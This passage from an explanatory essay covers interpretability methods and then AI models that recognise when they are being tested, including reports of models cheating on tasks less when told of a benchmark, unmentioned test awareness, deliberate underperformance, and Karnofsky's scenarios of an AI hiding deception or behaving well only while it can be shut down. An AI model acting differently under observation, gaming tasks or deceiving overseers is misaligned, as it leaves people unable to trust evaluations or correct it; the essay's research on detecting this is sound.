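The few connections that the two circuits share may matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues removed the larger circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 45.8%, even though 1,062 of the smaller circuit's 1,158 connections remained. They also found a core of three connections that was 86.7% accurate alone. When they excluded this core, they found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the whole task, and they could do without it only by treating the two possible orders of names as separate tasks. They tested each circuit by setting all the other connections, about 96% of the total, to zero. This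 shows that a circuit can do the task when the model is in a very unnatural state, but not that GPT-2 ordinarily does it that way.

### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can also have different structures but do the same thing. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger, which could suggest that the models process rare words differently.

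Further tests gave no reliable sign of this. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and internal states from one group could replace those from another. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect a real difference, because they did so in small networks that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two separate rules. So low overlap, the main evidence in Chen and colleagues' study, isn't enough to show that two circuits compute differently.

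Some of the variety in circuits comes from how researchers search for them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) notes that the choice of settings can do the same, and proposes running the search under many settings and trusting the parts that recur.

Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view, on which an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. Current circuits often fall short of that standard too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that disabling a circuit made of large components harmed performance on other tasks as much as on the circuit's own task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but they shared few neurons across examples of the same task.

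### Can any network implement any algorithm?

A more ambitious approach is to start with an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. If intervening on the algorithm's steps has the same effects as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Given a matching pair followed by a mismatched one, the network answers "no". The researcher then replaces the activations that supposedly represent the first pair's result with those from a run in which that pair didn't match. The algorithm would now compare two mismatches, so the answer should change to "yes". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after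 which the network's answer is the same as the algorithm's.

A single unit rarely holds the result of a check, so the researcher also needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

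The theorem holds because, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and set the activations to values that produce that answer. The map itself then computes the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on randomly initialised Pythia models and reached 100% accuracy on the indirect object task. These models can't do the task, so they fall outside the theorem. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability as training progressed. A non-linear map failed on names it hadn't been trained on. Researchers can therefore guard against an empty result by trying the method on an untrained network, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps, and by testing the map on inputs held back from its training.

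*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but denies that it makes the approach worthless. It argues that a network may implement many algorithms in this minimal sense, and that only some of them explain its behaviour. A good explanation predicts what the network will do with new inputs. For instance, if a model compares prices by a general method, the same internal variables should still predict its answers when the currency changes. An elaborate map fitted to old examples gives no reason to expect its predictions to hold in the new case.

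That reply turns a question about what the network really computes into one that further tests can answer, but it doesn't settle which maps to allow. Linear maps have worked well for language models, and according to the paper, there is no known pretrained large language model in which a causal variable needs a non-linear map. However, researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

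### Stating the assumptions

Some researchers have proved that a single explanation can be recovered under stronger assumptions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) proves this for certain generative models by assuming, among other conditions, that the true causal model is the simplest one that fits, where "simplest" means having sparse connections. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) assumes that many low-level parts play similar roles. Anyone who applies these results to a particular model has to argue that the assumptions hold for it.

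Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims about a model's internals should list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a good score on some check as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. A second audit of thirty papers also found no such section, but this is much weaker evidence because the reviewers worked from titles and abstracts.

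Activation patching depends on assumptions, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant one. A researcher who wrote these assumptions down for the miniature network would have a reason to remove a and b together, which would reveal the backup.

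## Models that recognise tests, and risks that have not yet appeared

Most measurements of behaviour assume that a system acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately broke this assumption by writing software that detected an official emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, so the results were a poor guide to emissions on the road. A language model might behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

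### Can models recognise a test?

One way to test whether models recognise tests is to show them transcripts from tests and from real use, and ask which are which. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

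The summary measure was the *AUROC*, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues also found that every model judged real conversations with Claude more realistic than real conversations with other companies' models. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Someone who mixes transcripts from several companies may therefore be measuring a reaction to writing style, and this can change which model seems most aware.

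The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined models' awareness of being tested as well as their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company, on tasks that offered chances to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the user and the results of commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

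The simulation was convincing. When the institute ran ordinary coding tasks in it, the best model picked out the simulated transcript from a pair only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, probably because of the tasks themselves. Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of awareness may do less harm, because if the same unusual task came up in real use, the model would suspect a test there too, and the test would still be representative.

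### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Developers usually measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The institute's later comparison of two Claude models, reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), shows why this is unreliable. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. The rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

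Researchers have therefore looked for awareness in models' activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built linear probes for six openly available models. At the best layer, each probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, while at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

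The probes might have detected the format of benchmark questions, which look different from ordinary chat, rather than awareness of being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks, and that they failed to generalise to free-form prompts in experiments that partly controlled for format.

Checking a detector properly requires cases where the right answer is known. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases by training a model to add a marker to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the marker from earlier activations using ten linear probes and two newer methods, but none did reliably better than chance.

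The marker is an imperfect label. Under one standard instruction, it appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. It may partly indicate that a prompt looks like an exam question. If so, a detector of broader awareness would seem to fail when judged against the marker, even if it worked. Still, there is little reason to trust a method in harder cases if it can't predict such an obvious signal.

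### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models, only five of which complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between apparent tests and apparent real use.

Some newer models show larger effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blogger gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took only a couple of days, and the blogger calls it very tentative.

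If the effect is real, the 34% probably underestimates how often Fable 5.2 would cheat on this task in real use. Suppose it recognised the test unaided in 30% of runs and cheated in 7% of those. It must then have cheated in (0.34 − 0.30 × 0.07) / 0.70, or about 46%, of the remaining runs.

Telling a model about a test is slightly different from the model recognising one itself. Anthropic came closer to testing recognition directly with Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research explains that the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had made the model look better behaved than it was, although suppressing a feature can also affect a model in other ways.

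Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that a model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its abilities than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. A single rate of awareness is therefore not enough to determine how much to correct a score, or in which direction.

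Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

### What a clean result is worth

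Recognition makes an unsafe model more likely to pass a safety test, so it lowers the likelihood ratio of a good result.

Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. The table shows how strongly a result with no misbehaviour favours the safe model.

| What the unsafe model recognises | Ratio after 50 clean scenarios | Ratio after 100 |
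|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 194 | 38,000 |
| Each scenario with probability 45%, independently | 17 | 286 |
| All the scenarios with probability 45%, otherwise none | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Every scenario in which it would have misbehaved | 1 | 1 |

Someone who starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe should lower it to about 0.06% in the top row, but only to about 4.8% in the third.

The third row also shows why running more scenarios may not help. If a single feature lets the model recognise every scenario as a test, the ratio can never exceed 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2. Making half the scenarios realistic in a different way would help more than doubling the number of scenarios. The usual bound on the failure rate after a test without failures has the same weakness, because it applies only to behaviour under test conditions.

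The institute's case study found no sabotage by any of the four models. Souly and colleagues call this initial evidence that the early version of Opus 4.5 does not tend to sabotage research, but they warn that a model might do so only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. One outside organisation went further, according to Heidari and colleagues, and declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

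### A failed attempt gives a lower bound

One genuine success on a capability test proves that a model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it failed with the prompt, tools and amount of computation used. This is true even if the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

Let s(e) be a model's expected score with the set-up e. If capability means the best score that any set-up could achieve, then

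capability = max s(e) over all possible set-ups ≥ s(e) for the set-up tested

A tester can try only a few set-ups, so the result is a lower bound.

The wording of a question alone can change the bound substantially. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 one question about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it labelled between 0% and 5% of them as tests. When they asked instead where the same transcripts came from, it labelled over 89% that way. Across models, a fixed set of questions chosen for an older model gave an AUROC up to 0.08 lower than questions chosen for each model.

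In a search for the best prompt, some candidates will look good by luck, because there are 21,699 ways to choose between one and five questions from Li and colleagues' list of 20. The researchers therefore chose the questions on a fifth of the transcripts and, in a validation study, checked them on others. Without such a check, the best score found may be higher than the model's expected score, and so may not be a lower bound.

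Li and colleagues describe their method as an upper bound on spontaneous awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. But the bound holds only if they found the best questions and the models answered honestly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the honesty assumption.

Tools raise the bound by removing obstacles that have little to do with the main task. A model that makes mistakes multiplying two 20-digit numbers step by step can get the right answer every time by running a short program.

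A larger budget allows more attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, a tester who makes 20 independent attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success. Someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one, and can use it if they can tell which attempt worked. A larger budget can also allow longer reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied considerably between models.

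A model can get a score that is too low by deliberately underperforming, or too high by cheating. When METR assessed GPT-5, it used AI to check the model's reasoning for signs of either. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but the review found many cases of cheating. Outside testers also depend partly on what developers disclose. METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

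### Why METR finds measurement harder

As models improve, testers also run out of tasks that are hard enough to measure them. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set it uses to estimate time horizons from 170 to 228 tasks, and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Two months later, METR reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

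*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduces the new set of harder tasks behind the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested, so those people's results are no longer much use as a ceiling. Human results are also expensive to collect, since one attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a year later one attempt at a task as long as the horizon would take nearly seven working weeks.

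The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is therefore much more certain than the horizons themselves, unless METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

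The larger difficulty is that research involves judgement as well as problems with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the open-ended tasks that METR added for this reason. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are informative, but they depend on the judges' standards and, like any failures, give only lower bounds on what models can do.

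METR has also begun to look for evidence of AI's effects inside companies. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is closer to what people want to know than a score on prepared tasks. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers can't check its reasoning.

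### Karnofsky's four problems

These difficulties all concern existing models, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is more concerned with later ones. His *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do. It gives four reasons why a good test result might be less reassuring for an AI system.

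- *The Lance Armstrong problem.* Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but he had a sophisticated operation for hiding his drug use. If developers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving people less often, it may have become more honest, or better at deception, or better at judging when someone would catch it.
- *The King Lear problem.* Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding how to divide his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. Similarly, an AI system might behave well as long as people can shut it down and badly once they can't. Nobody can safely run a test in which the system really has that power.
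- *The lab mice problem.* The AI systems of the time were not capable enough to show the behaviour that worried Karnofsky most, such as manipulating their supervisors. Studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice.
- *The first contact problem.* Systems far more capable than people might reason in ways that nobody can follow, or cooperate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless. Methods that worked on earlier systems could fail without anyone noticing.

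Karnofsky thinks that looking inside models could help with the Armstrong problem, and that training aimed at a system's worst possible behaviour could help with the Lear problem. He expects the lab mice problem to be temporary, but worries that by the time it ends, AI may be advancing too fast for safety research to keep up.

### How far Steinhardt's replies go

In his essay on measuring and forecasting risks, Steinhardt had already argued that researchers can create situations now that are analogous to the worst risks. For instance, they can study whether a model learns to fool weak supervisors, such as crowd workers with little time. He was responding to people with similar worries, who argued that nobody could measure these risks until they occurred, because a system might be easy to control until it became clever enough to fool people consistently.

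His other reply is that researchers can measure a trend without extrapolating it. Experiments had already shown networks suddenly learning to generalise, and agents suddenly learning to exploit a flawed reward. A researcher who found such a jump would have evidence that dangerous behaviour doesn't always develop gradually.

He applies this to unexpected events in general, arguing that people who measured systematically did better than those who didn't. Most polls before the 2016 American election showed a close race, although many commentators had dismissed Trump's chances. By December 2005, American subprime mortgages issued six months earlier already had unusually high rates of missed payments. Both examples were chosen with hindsight, and the mortgage data did not prevent the financial crisis, so they show that warnings can be available, not that people will act on them.

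The replies largely answer the lab mice problem. Karnofsky himself wanted researchers to build AI systems with early versions of the dangerous traits, and Donnelly and colleagues' model with the marker is one such system. Other systems have begun to misbehave without being specially trained to. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This fits Steinhardt's second reply, since the measurements made a reassuring estimate less certain.

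The replies offer a way to test solutions to the Armstrong problem. Researchers can train a model to hide something and, because they know what it is hiding, check whether a detector finds it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code differently in tests and in real use. After they removed every mention of tests they had detected in the models' reasoning, the difference between behaviour in tests and in real use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. This confirms that searching for such mentions can miss the behaviour, but it doesn't provide a working detector. Even a detector that catches every deliberately trained case might miss deception that arose in another way.

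The Lear problem is harder to answer by analogy. An experiment can give a model a little unsupervised power, or make it appear to have more. The developers learn something important if the model abuses that power, but if it doesn't, they still have to assume that it would behave the same way with much more. If the model recognised the experiment, its good behaviour gives them no evidence for that assumption.

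Steinhardt's replies help least with risks that have not yet appeared. Researchers can measure how well weak supervisors control stronger systems, and how this changes as the difference in ability grows. Steinhardt is right that such measurements can expose an unreliable trend, and a sudden breakdown would be a good reason to stop. But a smooth trend could not show that supervision will still work far beyond the largest difference tested.

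### Should governments rely on tests?

Most oversight of AI depends on tests before release. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that this is unstable because the tests are part of the system they are meant to check. Developers compete on public scores and train their models to improve them, so the scores gradually stop reflecting safety or usefulness. Training can adapt a model to a test without anybody intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which its engineers had to devise.

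The usual response is to replace a worn-out benchmark with a harder one. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary but think that it treats each failure as an isolated fault. They want regulators to supervise the measurements as well as the models, and propose three principles:

- *Reflexive oversight* means regularly asking whether a measure still captures what matters, and who gets to decide. If a platform's AI raises user engagement by promoting divisive posts, the review should ask who is being harmed, not whether engagement went up.
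- *Metrics pluralism* means keeping several measures separate instead of combining them into one score, which can hide a loss of safety behind a gain in capability.
- *Learning from metric decay* means investigating why a measure failed. Warning signs include sudden saturation, leading models with nearly identical scores, and higher scores without better results in real use.

They would also give every major evaluation framework a *sunset clause*, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

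The claim that all measures inevitably decay under enough pressure is too strong for the evidence. Heavy reuse of the ImageNet and Kaggle test sets did surprisingly little damage. A sunset clause also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, because the test changes. Regulators could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a while.

The instruments are worth checking even if their decay isn't inevitable. Gasser and colleagues compare AI oversight to the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror was slightly the wrong shape but passed its tests because the testing equipment was miscalibrated. Nobody had made an effective independent check. Unlike a model, the mirror could not adapt to the test, but in both cases repeating the same test would only have confirmed the mistake.

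An independent check must be able to fail for different reasons from the checks it supplements. A model may be able to recognise several pre-release tests as tests, so keeping their scores separate would not solve the problem. Monitoring the system in real use is a better complement. Researchers exposed Volkswagen in a similar way, by measuring emissions on the road. Yet a March 2026 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited by Gasser and colleagues, found that monitoring after release still lacked validated methods and even a common vocabulary. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first serious failure, so it can't replace testing before release.
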